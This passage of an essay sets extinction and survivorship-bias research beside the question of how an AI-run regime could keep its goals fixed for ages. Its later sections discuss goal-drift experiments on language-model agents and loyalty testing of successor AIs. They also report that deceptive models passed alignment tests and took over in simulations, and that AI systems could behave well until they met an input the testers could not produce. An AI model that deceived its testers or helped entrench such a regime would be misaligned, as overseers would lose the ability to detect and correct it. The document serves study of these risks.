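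When the bacteria evolved alongside the worms, the populations that could only self-fertilize died out, according to the review *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*. In populations that could also mate with other worms, this outcrossing became more common. This is probably because self-fertilization produces genetically very similar offspring, so bacteria that can infect one can infect most of the others. Outcrossing creates new combinations of genes, so the offspring vary more and the same bacteria are less likely to infect most of them.

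The controls separate the effect of the bacteria's evolution from the effect of their presence. In populations where the bacteria did not evolve with the worms, the males disappeared, which means that self-fertilization took over. Bacteria kept with worms that did not evolve with them became less infectious than bacteria that had coevolved with their hosts. So the worms and bacteria evolved in response to each other, and outcrossing gave the worms an advantage only when the bacteria kept evolving.

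This is strong evidence that an evolving enemy can destroy a population that adapts too slowly, but it applies to very harmful enemies such as *Serratia*, and many parasites are milder. In *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) found that parasites preserve outcrossing only if they do a great deal of harm.

The worms needed new combinations of genes to resist infection, not new bodies, so the result does not show that living fossils are at risk because their bodies stay the same. A fish could keep the same skeleton for 100 million years while its immune system changed continually, and its fossils would not show the immune changes. Gars have a low mutation rate, but they reproduce sexually and so still reshuffle the genetic variants they have. Red Queen dynamics threaten a lineage when the traits its enemies exploit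 stay the same, and the shape of its bones may not be one of those traits. Similarly, the danger to a regime would depend on whether its opponents could learn to exploit the particular things it refused to change.

### Rotifers that dry up and blow away

Bdelloid rotifers appear to have survived for tens of millions of years without sex, the defence that saved the worms. These microscopic animals live in fresh water and damp moss, and there are more than 450 species. Nobody has ever found a male, and females produce daughters from unfertilized eggs. *Evidence Supporting the Uptake and Genomic Incorporation of Environmental DNA* puts the group's age at 35 to 60 million years or more. Most animal lineages that give up sex die out much sooner.

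More than 60 species of fungi and similar organisms attack bdelloid rotifers, and an infection can wipe out a laboratory population within weeks. But bdelloids can survive being completely dried out, for up to nine years according to Science News. Wilson and Sherman showed in *Anciently asexual bdelloid rotifers escape lethal fungal parasites* (2010) that drying could rid laboratory populations of a deadly fungus. The dry rotifers can then blow away on the wind and start new populations free of it.

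Later fieldwork found the same pattern. Imperial College London's *Study sheds new light on sexless creature* reports that rotifers from wind traps, and from moss higher on trees, had almost no disease. Drought killed the fungi but not the rotifers. The fungi can keep evolving, but this helps them little if the rotifers keep moving to places the fungi have not reached.

Bdelloids may also defend themselves with foreign genes. About 10 per cent of their genes seem to come from bacteria, fungi, plants and other non-animals, roughly ten times the share in other animals. *Horizontal gene transfer in bdelloid rotifers is ancient, ongoing and more frequent* reports that this gene transfer is more common in species from habitats that dry out, which suggests that drying helps foreign DNA to get in.

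Nowell, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Bdelloid rotifers deploy horizontally acquired biosynthetic genes against a fungal pathogen*, tested whether the foreign genes help against disease by exposing two similar species to a fungus. Within 72 hours, the fungus killed 18 per cent of *Adineta ricciae* and 71 per cent of *Adineta vaga*. Foreign genes made up about 11.5 per cent of each species' genes but 23 to 32 per cent of the genes that became much more active during infection. That share was only about 14 or 15 per cent when *A. vaga* dried out or recovered from drying. The most overrepresented genes resembled bacterial genes for making antibiotics, and their activity rose nearly ten times as much in the resistant species as in the susceptible one.

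This makes it plausible that bdelloids fight fungi with genes acquired from other organisms. However, foreign genes were also overrepresented among the genes that became much less active during infection, so some of the pattern may arise because foreign genes are unusually responsive. The experiment did not show that switching off the antibiotic genes would make the resistant rotifers sicker. Bdelloids also gain only about one foreign gene every 100,000 years, which is far too slow to replace sex.

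Bdelloids may not be completely asexual either. *Genomic signatures of recombination in a natural population of the bdelloid rotifer* compared the genomes of 11 wild *A. vaga* and found combinations of variants that are hard to explain unless individuals exchange DNA. Nowell and colleagues note that later work has overturned or reinterpreted apparently decisive evidence on both sides. If bdelloids exchange genes, they would be a weaker example of survival without sex, but the evidence that they escape fungi by drying out would still hold.

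### Refuges and living fossils

The worms and rotifers suggest that a lineage can survive without keeping up with its rivals if it has few dangerous enemies or strong competitors, if those rivals evolve slowly, or if it can leave them behind. Darwin similarly attributed the survival of the platypus to the limited competition in fresh water.

Vermeij and Roopnarine think refuges are the main reason new predators and competitors seldom drive species extinct. The newcomers take over the best part of a species' habitat, but the species survives where the newcomers are absent or ineffective. Crinoids (relatives of starfish), brachiopods and glypheid lobsters once lived at a wider range of depths, often in shallow seas. Over the past 66 million years these groups have become more restricted to deep water, although some crinoids and brachiopods still live in the shallows.

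A species can grow better outside its refuge than inside it. Some Amazonian trees grow better on clay but live only on poor white sand, because other trees outcompete them on clay. Conversely, introduced species often become more abundant for a time in a new country, where they have left their natural enemies behind. Without evidence like this, one could call any place a refuge simply because an old lineage survived there.

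Moving into a refuge should reduce the risk from rivals, λ_r, but it could raise or lower the risk from physical shocks, λ_p. A smaller range makes it easier for one disaster to kill every population, but Vermeij and Roopnarine suggest that unproductive places such as deep water suffer less when the food supply collapses elsewhere.

Tadpole shrimps fit the refuge explanation well. Their pools dry out, so fish can't live in them, and wind can carry their eggs to new pools. The shrimps may also escape parasites this way, though this is a guess based on bdelloid rotifers. Quillworts may fit too, since many live in temporary pools or nutrient-poor lakes where fewer plants can compete with them. Neither group has become rare or confined to one small area, so a refuge can be a type of habitat found all over the world.

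Coelacanths only partly fit this pattern. The ancestors of *Latimeria* moved to deep slopes, as old marine groups generally retreated into deep water, and this might explain why *Latimeria* survived when its relatives did not. But nobody can tell whether rivals drove those ancestors out of shallower water. A deep-water refuge also can't explain the stability of *Mawsonia*, which lived in fresh and brackish water.

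Gars are harder to explain by a refuge from enemies, because they share North American rivers and lakes with many kinds of teleosts, including other predators. Either these fish do not compete closely with gars, or the gar's form works well enough that teleost evolution has not made it obsolete. A refuge therefore seems to help some living fossils survive, but not all of them need one.

The tuatara's history shows how a refuge can fail. The last of a once-widespread group, it survived in New Zealand, which had hardly any land mammals until people brought them, and it is now confined to a few dozen islands. Introduced species have most clearly driven native ones extinct on islands, and a lineage that has lived without certain predators for millions of years may have no defence when they arrive. The tuatara's safety therefore depends on keeping those predators off its islands.

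## Why survivors mislead: old lineages as a selected sample

Biologists who attribute a living fossil's persistence to its refuge, steady habitat or slow mutation start from a lineage that survived. Other lineages may have had the same advantages and died out anyway. Survivorship bias is the error of inferring causes from survivors without counting the lineages that died out. Explanations of living fossils are especially prone to it because biologists select these lineages for both surviving and keeping their form.

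The survival of old lineages also doesn't show that lineages become less likely to go extinct as they age. Coelacanths have come through several mass extinctions, but lineages that last this long may have been hardy from the start, or just lucky. Van Valen's law holds that a lineage's risk of extinction doesn't depend on its age, though later fossil studies have found some cases where the risk rises with age and others where it falls.

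### Risk and age in the fossil record

In most periods, young marine genera were more likely to die out than old ones. Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2008), in *The Red Queen revisited*, tested whether this was only because older genera tend to have more species and wider geographic ranges. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of extinction. Age still mattered after they had allowed for range and number of species, even within most taxonomic orders. The effect was strongest among the youngest genera, and among older ones there was no link between age and risk.

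Finnegan and colleagues warn that uneven sampling or the way palaeontologists divide fossils into genera could produce some of this pattern.

Later studies often describe the link with a Weibull curve, in which the extinction rate at age t is

h(t) = (Φ/θ) × (t/θ)^(Φ−1)

where θ sets the timescale and Φ the shape. If Φ is 1, the rate is constant, as Van Valen's law requires. Below 1 it falls with age, and above 1 it rises. With Φ = 0.5, for example, a species ten times as old as another has about a third of the risk.

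Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues (2025), in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, used a neural network trained on simulated fossil records to estimate Φ for shark and ray species in ten periods covering the past 145 million years. Young species were at greater risk of extinction in all ten periods, although in five the pattern was mixed, usually because risk also seemed to rise among some older species. Overall, the extinction rate fell by about two-thirds between the ages of 0.5 and 4.7 million years, then halved by 13.9 million, and was lowest at 49.5 million.

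The details depend on the method. When the researchers left out species recorded only once, the mixed pattern appeared in eight of the ten periods. When they applied an older Bayesian method to three periods around the end of the Cretaceous, risk rose with age instead. They argue that the older method exaggerates Φ when fossils are poorly dated, because it overestimates the lifespans of short-lived species. That is plausible, but poor dating limits their own result too. They place the highest risk in a species' first four million years, yet the typical shark fossil can be dated only to within five to seven million years. A simpler test does support the general direction, since risk fell with age in 22 of 30 geological stages, significantly so in 12, and never rose significantly.

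For insects, by contrast, Jouault, Nel and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic*, estimated Φ at 9.2 during the few million years of the end-Permian crisis, when about 83 per cent of insect genera died out. A value that high means that extinction risk rose steeply with age. They speculate that old lineages suited the forests of the time and could not adapt fast enough when different plants replaced them. The estimate is very uncertain (2.4 to 18.7), and their type of Bayesian method may exaggerate Φ. They found no effect of age in the calmer periods before and after, but those estimates were too uncertain to rule out a moderate rise or fall in risk.

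Finnegan and colleagues report that older marine genera also lost their usual advantage in the latest Permian. This fits a wider pattern that Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023) describe in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*. A lineage's usual protection against extinction may therefore fail in a catastrophe.

Kocáková and colleagues list other conflicting results from earlier studies, in which extinction risk fell with age in ammonoids, bryozoans and mammalian carnivores but rose in trilobites, conodonts and North American mammals. *The Clade Replacement Theory* (2024) says there is no consensus on whether or how age affects extinction. Higher risk in younger lineages seems to be the more common finding, but it does not hold in every group.

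### Safety in numbers

Neutral theory could explain why young species are in more danger of extinction without assuming that some species are tougher than others. In the theory, every individual in a community has the same chances of dying and reproducing, whatever its species, so the populations of species grow and shrink at random. Saulsbury, Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Age-Dependent Extinction and the Neutral Theory of Biodiversity*, worked out what this implies for extinction.

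A new species starts with few individuals and is easily lost. In a large community, its chance of lasting t generations is roughly 1/t, so its risk in the next generation is

−d/dt ln(1/t) = 1/t

A species that has lasted 1,000 generations has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out in the next generation, and a species that has lasted 10,000 has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The older species is safer because species that last have usually become numerous.

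This can't go on for ever, since no species can outgrow its community. Saulsbury and colleagues found that extinction risk levels off after about as many lifespans as the community has individuals. In a community of a million animals that each live for a year, that would take about a million years. After that, a species 100 million years old would be no safer than one of two million. The model may also explain Van Valen's straight lines. Palaeontologists miss many short-lived species, and without them the risk looks constant from the start.

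With plausible settings, the model closely matched the lifespans of graptolites, an extinct group of plankton. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, objects that many different processes could produce the same curve. Ecologists once took the mix of common and rare species in a community as evidence for neutral theory, and then found that several non-neutral models predicted it too. Johnson proposed a rival model in which species do not compete with each other at all:

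dX = rX dt + σX dW

Here X is the size of a species' population, r its growth rate, σ the strength of environmental fluctuations and dW a small random shock. The population cannot grow beyond a fixed limit K. Johnson calculates that young species can also be at greater risk in this model.

Saulsbury, Parins-Fukuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Johnson*, tried to reproduce the rival model and got a very different curve, in which species that reached the limit stayed there and never went extinct. They also point out that Johnson's way of calculating survival allows extinct species to come back. These seem to be serious faults in Johnson's example, but they don't undermine his general point. Saulsbury and colleagues accept that point, since they say they never claimed that a good fit proves species are neutral.

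A better test of neutral theory is whether common species outlast rare ones, as they should if old species are safe because they are numerous. *Abundance does not predict extinction risk in the fossil record* found no such link in radiolarians, single-celled plankton with glassy skeletons. This result counts against the theory in only one group, but the theory was supposed to do well in plankton.

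### How a durable minority takes over

Survivorship bias can also make risk appear to fall with age. Imagine 36,000 genera that all appear at once, each with a mean life of 10 million years and a risk that never changes. After 100 million years, the expected number of survivors is

36,000 × e^(−100/10) ≈ 1.6

So one or two genera would become extremely old by luck alone. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the genera instead have a mean life of 50 million years. The table shows both kinds.

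| Age in million years | Ordinary genera left | Durable genera left | Durable share | Average extinction rate per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,640 | 360 | 1% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 4,823 | 241 | 5% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 240 | 132 | 36% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 49 | 97% | 2.3% |

About 50 of the original 36,000 genera now survive, nearly all of them from the durable 1 per cent. The average extinction rate has fallen by more than three quarters, although no genus has become safer. A palaeontologist who studied only the survivors would get a very poor idea of what the original genera were like.

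Whether an old genus needs a special explanation depends on how long its relatives usually last. *Longevity of orders is related to the longevity of their constituent genera* (Bornholdt, Sneppen and Westphal, 2006) analysed about 37,000 marine genera and found a mean life of about 27 million years. If they had all faced the same constant risk of extinction, around 900 would have lasted at least 100 million years by chance.

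Real genera differed in their risk of extinction. Bornholdt and colleagues found that closely related genera had similar lifespans, and that average lifespans ranged from a few million years in some orders to about 100 million in others. Within most orders, lifespans varied about as much as they would if every genus faced the same constant risk, but across all genera they varied more. They conclude that a genus has a certain stability from its origin and that the timing of its extinction is random.

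Other fossils also suggest that related lineages tend to share a vulnerability to extinction. *Phylogenetic Clustering of Origination and Extinction across the Late Ordovician Mass Extinction* found that brachiopod extinctions were concentrated in related genera for most of a 120-million-year span. *Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that bivalve families with high extinction rates in the Mesozoic tended to have high rates in the Cenozoic too.

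Finnegan, Payne and Wang (2007), in *Why Are Genus Extinctions Age-Biased in the Marine Fossil Record?*, had already suggested that repeated, similar physical disasters remove the vulnerable genera and leave the resistant ones. It was still unclear how much of the age bias this could explain.

### Toughness and luck in 84 extinctions

Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, used the same database of marine genera to find out. For each of 84 extinction events, they took the genera alive just before it and calculated

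p_E(t) = share surviving event E, among those that had originated by time t

Moving t further back restricts the calculation to older and older genera. Survival generally rose with age, but the curves jumped sharply in places, many of them at earlier mass extinctions. The average age of the genera changed more smoothly at those points. The jumps suggest that the earlier extinctions had removed weak genera, and they are harder to explain if genera gradually get safer with age.

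The researchers then built a minimal model. Each genus gets a random toughness when it originates and keeps it for life. At each event, the model removes as many genera as really died out, starting with the weakest. With no adjustable parameters, the model explained 25 per cent of the variation in the 84 curves.

The model made old genera too safe, however, because a genus that had survived a severe event could never die out in a milder one. In one simulation of an extinction event 256 million years ago, all 585 genera that died out had originated within about the previous 34 million years, whereas the fossil record shows that some much older genera died out too.

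To fix this, Tikhonov and colleagues added luck. At each event, every genus draws a random factor that multiplies its toughness for that event only. In logarithms,

log effective toughness = log toughness + log luck

Toughness has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, and luck has a standard deviation of σ, the model's only adjustable number. If σ is zero, toughness alone determines which lineages go extinct. If σ is very large, extinctions are random and Van Valen's law holds.

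The best fit was σ = 1.52, which gives a variance of 2.3 for luck, compared with 1 for toughness. Luck therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the variance in effective toughness among new genera at any one event. Toughness matters more over a long history, because a genus keeps the same toughness from one event to the next, while its luck changes each time.

This version explained 64.3 per cent of the variation. Its predicted survival rates correlated with the real ones at 0.95 and were typically within six percentage points of them. In the fitted model, about 57 per cent of extinctions were due to bad luck, meaning that the genus was tough enough to survive the event but had a poor luck factor.

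That does not mean that more than half of real extinctions were accidents, because the model combines all traits into one number, while an ice age and a volcanic eruption test different traits. A genus that can stand cold but dies of acid seawater counts as unlucky in the model.

Finally, the researchers let toughness change with age at a constant rate λ:

x(t) = x₀ × e^(λ(t − t₀))

where x₀ is the toughness of a genus at its origin, t₀. This hardly improved the fit, and the best value of λ was within 0.001 of zero per million years. Even at 0.001, toughness would grow by only about 10 per cent in 100 million years. By comparison, one standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides it by 4.6. The falling risk among marine genera therefore needs no general tendency to toughen with age.

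### What the pooled curves leave open

A single growth rate for all genera is an average, so λ could be near zero even if some lineages became tougher as they aged and others weaker. Tikhonov and colleagues make this point and add that testing for such changes would require comparing individual lineages.

Their test also assumed that safety grows at a constant rate. This is a poor match for neutral theory, in which most of the gain comes early, while a species is still rare. Johnson's warning applies here too, because a good fit does not show that fixed toughness is the only possible cause. The jumps at earlier mass extinctions are better evidence for winnowing than the fit is.

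Age could also bring some safety through geographic range. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* reports that older lineages tend to have larger ranges, and widespread lineages tend to last longer. But Heim and Peters (2011), in *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera*, distinguish two explanations. Lineages may spread as they age, or, in another case of survivorship bias, those that are already widespread may survive longer because distant populations can recolonise places where the lineage has died out.

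We can't learn much about a single genus from a model that works well for thousands of them. Saulsbury says of neutral theory, in the University of Kansas' *Scientists may have cracked the ‘aging process’ in species* (2024), that a whole community's extinctions can be predictable even when the fate of a single species is not. The pooled curves can't show whether gars are unusually tough or were lucky at every mass extinction since the Jurassic.

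### Fast starts among identical lineages

Survivors can look special even when every lineage has the same prospects. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, modelled groups that each begin with one species. Every species splits in two at a rate of 0.5107 per million years (λ, here a rate of splitting) and dies out at a rate of 0.5 (μ). The chance that a group still exists after T million years is

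s = (λ − μ) / (λ − μe^(−(λ−μ)T))

For T = 500 this comes to 2.1 per cent. Half of all groups are gone within about two million years.

The groups that last tend to be those that happened to multiply quickly at first, since a group with only one or two species is easily lost. In Budd and Mann's example, a surviving group with 10,000 living species starts out diversifying at about 100 times the underlying rate and then slows down. The underlying rates in the model never change, though a biologist might look for a cause of the early burst and the later slowdown.

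Budd and Mann think this bias can also affect measured rates of change in form. If so, it might explain part of the coelacanths' early burst of change and later slowdown, though not the difference between their structures and their proportions. They advise against generalising from large or surviving groups without also studying small and extinct ones.

### What a living fossil can show

A living fossil proves that persistence is possible. The tadpole shrimp has kept its build for some 200 million years, so any theory that no complex animal could do so is wrong. But a living fossil is weak evidence of how often lineages persist, because that depends on how many started out and failed.

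We also can't tell from a surviving lineage alone which of its traits kept it alive. Suppose that 10 of 50 very old lineages have unusually low mutation rates. If a fifth of the lineages that died out also had low rates, the trait made no difference to survival. For most proposed causes, nobody knows the figure for extinct lineages, since traits such as mutation rate do not fossilise. A historian studying a single long-lived regime would have even less to compare.

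Where extinct relatives are known, they help test whether a trait explains a lineage's survival. Most extinct coelacanths shared the basic build of the two living species, so the build may have helped, but it didn't guarantee survival. Experiments can avoid survivorship bias. Comparisons between bdelloid rotifers that dried out and others that did not show that drying out protects them from fungi, and this evidence would hold even if the group were young.

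If some lineages are more durable than others, an old lineage is more likely to be a durable one, so its age is some evidence that it will last. In the invented example, a genus that had reached 100 million years would almost certainly be of the durable kind and could be expected to last another 50 million. But this holds only while the dangers stay the same. Tikhonov and colleagues found two fairly mild extinction events, about 282 and 245 million years ago, that killed 12 and 14 per cent of genera but an unusually large number of very old ones. Those genera had survived earlier disasters, but whatever had protected them did not work against these.

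A group that survives a mass extinction can continue for millions of years with only a fraction of its former variety, and Penn State reports that this lack of diversity leaves it more exposed to the next crisis. Coelacanths are in roughly this position.

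## How an AI-run regime could keep its goals fixed

Unlike coelacanths, which lasted without anyone planning it, a regime that used AI to hold power could deliberately work to stay the same. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that it could succeed for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Their argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

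The argument is that the regime's founders could store their goals in detail and computers could copy them without error. AI systems would then interpret the goals and act on them. The regime would check the loyalty of any new systems and spread its equipment widely enough to survive disasters.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the regime already dominates the world economically and militarily, and that people can solve the alignment problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it yet, but they think a regime would need to solve only an easier version. Its AI systems would not have to be smarter than humans, and their goals would only have to be close to what the founders wanted. They also would not have to compete with unaligned AI, because the regime could ban its rivals' systems. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned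 AI systems to end up in charge, but they leave open whether those systems could keep their own goals fixed.

They argue that such a regime is feasible, but they say little about how likely anyone is to build one and don't claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists. They consider the parts of the argument about storage and surviving threats solid. They are less sure about alignment and about preventing goals from changing, because they can't rule out every cause of change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a regime could achieve that by giving up all economic and technological progress.

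### Storing goals in minds

Human regimes have to pass their goals from one leader to the next. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Written doctrine helps only partly. For example, the Bible's writers did not record enough of their views for us to tell what they would have thought about moral questions raised by new technologies.

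A regime with AGI could preserve a mind that answers such questions. This might be a detailed computer copy of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. The regime could have many kinds of goals, such as banning certain weapons, honouring a particular religion or making all major decisions democratically.

How well this works depends on how AI systems represent their goals. If a system stored its goals separately, for example as a formula that scores possible outcomes, the regime could protect the formula and let the rest of the system learn freely. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can change them. AGI's values might be similar, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime could keep its goals even then.

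### Three copies and a majority vote

Computers store information as bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. Suppose that a stored bit has a chance p of flipping to the wrong value in a year. A regime could keep three copies, compare them every year and reset any copy that disagrees with the other two. The result is wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year. The chance that exactly two flip is 3p²(1 − p) and the chance that all three flip is p³, so the total is

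3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a thousand, the chance of a wrong result is about three in a million. More copies reduce it further.

| Copies of each bit | Chance per year that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion |
| 13 | 1 in 590 quadrillion |

With 13 copies, a billion-bit text would have about a 1 in 600 chance of picking up a single error in a million years. But that holds only if the regime keeps repairing the copies. If it left three copies alone for 1,000 years and then took a vote, each copy would have a 43 per cent chance of being wrong and the majority a 40 per cent chance, so the vote would hardly help.

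The error-correcting codes used in practice need much less extra space than whole copies do. A regime can also use redundancy to protect its calculations, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. A calculation that would otherwise take w operations then takes roughly w × log(w), which Finnveden and colleagues consider manageable even for very long calculations.

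All these figures assume that errors occur in each copy independently. Suppose that one error in 100 comes from a shared cause that corrupts every copy at once. This adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 per year, which adding more copies would not reduce. The added risk is about three times the risk from independent errors with three copies.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that errors are not independent when something large happens, such as a meteor hitting a computer. They reply that such events are rare and easy to notice, so a regime could keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. This is a good answer to local accidents, but it doesn't help with a mistake in the original text or in the software that compares the copies, because every site would have the same mistake.

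### Digital copying, genes and canalization

Genes are much harder to preserve exactly. Even at the very low mutation rate measured in the epaulette shark, a billion letters of DNA would accumulate about 700,000 mutations along one line of descent over a million generations. Gar genomes change slowly, but they also accumulate mutations.

A regime could also repair its goals on purpose. Once a mutation is in both strands of a cell's DNA, the cell has no original to check against. Natural selection can remove the mutation, but only if it harms the animals that carry it. The AI running the regime could compare its stored goals with an archived copy and undo a change before it had any effect.

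Canalization protects an animal's form by hiding the effects of mutations without removing the mutations, so stress can expose many at once, as in the Mexican cavefish. Something similar could happen if a regime's supervisors blocked bad decisions by its AI systems but left the systems unchanged. Faults would accumulate unseen until the supervision failed. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequently resetting AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state, which would remove the accumulated faults.

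They also point out that exact digital copying would remove most of the variation that selection depends on, so harmful self-copying programs, the digital counterpart of diseases, would be unlikely to evolve by accident. Some variation would remain, because AI systems with different tasks would have different experiences.

These advantages apply to copies. When a regime retrains an AI system, it deliberately changes the numbers that determine the system's behaviour. Comparing the old and new versions bit by bit would show that they differ, but not whether they have the same goals. A retrained or replacement system is therefore more like an offspring than a copy, and the arithmetic of majority votes does not show that its goals will match its predecessor's.

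### Old goals in new situations

Even a perfectly preserved goal needs interpreting. Suppose the founders banned weapons of mass destruction, and 500 years later someone invents a medical technology that could also kill millions. An archived AI system with the founders' values would have no information about it. Somebody would have to explain the technology before the system could judge whether the ban applies, and the explanation could influence its judgment.

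Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting up several fresh copies of the original system, briefing them in different ways and letting them discuss the question. A majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds could cancel out random changes in their values. If the copies still disagreed, the regime could choose a safe but imperfect option, or keep its systems away from whatever had caused the disagreement.

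In the extreme, an AI-run regime could stop philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress so that fewer new questions came up. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a regime that halted technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. They also note that if careful moral reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, a regime that went on reflecting could not keep whatever goals it happened to start with.

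A regime would also need a way to tell good interpretation of its goals from drift. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still lack a standard for this. When a military AI agent changes its priorities, it can be hard to tell whether it is responding properly to new intelligence or has drifted by misreading its commander's intent.

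Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, accepts that digital systems could preserve values perfectly for a very long time, but sees restarts as a way to end a lock-in. A restarted system would return to an earlier set of goals that no longer fitted the world, and might lose control while it caught up. The organisation also proposes adding random errors to the system or designing it to wear out.

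Both views of restarts can be right, because the effect depends on who controls them. A regime that reset a few systems at a time, while others kept watch and explained what had changed, would lose little. A forced restart of every system at once could leave it unable to govern. Formation Research says its idea of a built-in restart would fail if the AI system could change its own design, and a dominant regime would presumably remove a restart mechanism that threatened it. The objection is therefore stronger against resets as a cure for drift. A reset restores the old goals but erases what the system has learned, and relearning it could cause the same drift again.

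### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal. They scored drift from 0 (none, compared with a run without pressure) to 1 (the maximum) and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

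With a plainly worded instruction, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic instruction nearly eliminated the drift. The models did worse when they had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64. Follow-up tests gave weak evidence that the models were imitating their own earlier actions and that the length of the record mattered much less.

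Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models, running each experiment ten times. Under pressure alone, these models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over the fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 steps. Each model received the original instruction and the full record of GPT-4o mini's actions, then ran the fund for ten more steps.

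Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, usually further than before. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering mostly recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was simpler, most models recovered well.

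Of these experiments, this one is most like a change of leadership in an AI-run regime. The successors had not drifted when they started from a clean record, but several drifted after reading their predecessor's record. A regime could reduce this risk by withholding old records, though its new systems would then know less about their work. The experiment tested only short runs with two opposed goals and did not retrain any model.

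Inherited habits can also keep a system pursuing its original goal. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its main instruction to keeping emissions low. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This might help a regime resist new orders, but it would also make a mistaken goal harder to correct.

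More recent agents seem to keep track of a goal for longer. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked four newer systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, to build video games from written descriptions. The runs averaged about 1,000 calls to the model, and the longest took 14,407. According to the logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal. But nobody was trying to change their goals, and a typical game took hours to build, whereas the regime would be meant to last for centuries.

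Long runs can also fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. A majority vote would handle such breakdowns well if they happened to different copies at different times.

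Voting among the copies would be less effective against drift towards values they share. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), three models readily broke instructions that conflicted with strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. If every copy favours the same values, a vote can confirm the drift instead of cancelling it.

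Using models from different companies might not solve this. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models 150,000 questions each and compared the answers with surveys of about 95,000 people. The more advanced models clustered closely together. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Models with similar values don't necessarily make the same mistakes, but a regime couldn't safely assume their mistakes would be independent.

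### Checking the loyalty of successors

A regime that wants better AI systems has to decide whether to trust each new one. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing each candidate in many simulated situations, including crises in which it could betray the regime. Inspectors would also examine its internal workings for signs that it was trying to tell whether it was being tested. To avoid being outwitted, the regime could make each new system only slightly more capable than the last and have several older ones check it.

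Simulations could fail to reveal some betrayals. A system might behave well until it saw something the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The system could easily check the factors, but the testers' computers might be unable to find them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system closely whenever it meets an unprecedented input. They think a regime willing to fund the work would more likely than not be able to eventually build AI whose workings are clear enough to inspect, though they have considerable uncertainty about this.

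Tests can also favour the wrong systems. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models AI systems as a population in which those that score well on alignment tests leave more successors. In most of the simulations, deceptive models that scored highly took over. No single safeguard prevented this without greatly reducing performance, though a combination did much better. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but selection in biology also favours whatever reproduces, and here systems reproduce by passing the test.

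Small risks add up over many replacements. If each one has a chance ε of introducing a change of goals that nobody notices, the chance that the goals survive n replacements is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose that a regime replaces its AI systems every ten years. If each replacement had a 1 per cent chance of changing the regime's goals, the goals would have an even chance of changing within about 690 years. For a 90 per cent chance of keeping them for a million years, the chance of a change at each replacement would have to be about one in a million. No existing test of an AI system's goals is close to that reliable.

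The calculation assumes that nobody ever notices and reverses a change. If an archived copy of the original system could judge every successor, a mistake in one generation would not have to pass to the next. But the original would understand less and less of what later generations were doing. If each generation instead judged only the next one, it would understand what it was judging better, but small changes could build up over the generations. A regime could avoid the problem by never improving its AI, so the case for a very long-lasting regime is strongest for one that stops developing.

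### Surviving disasters

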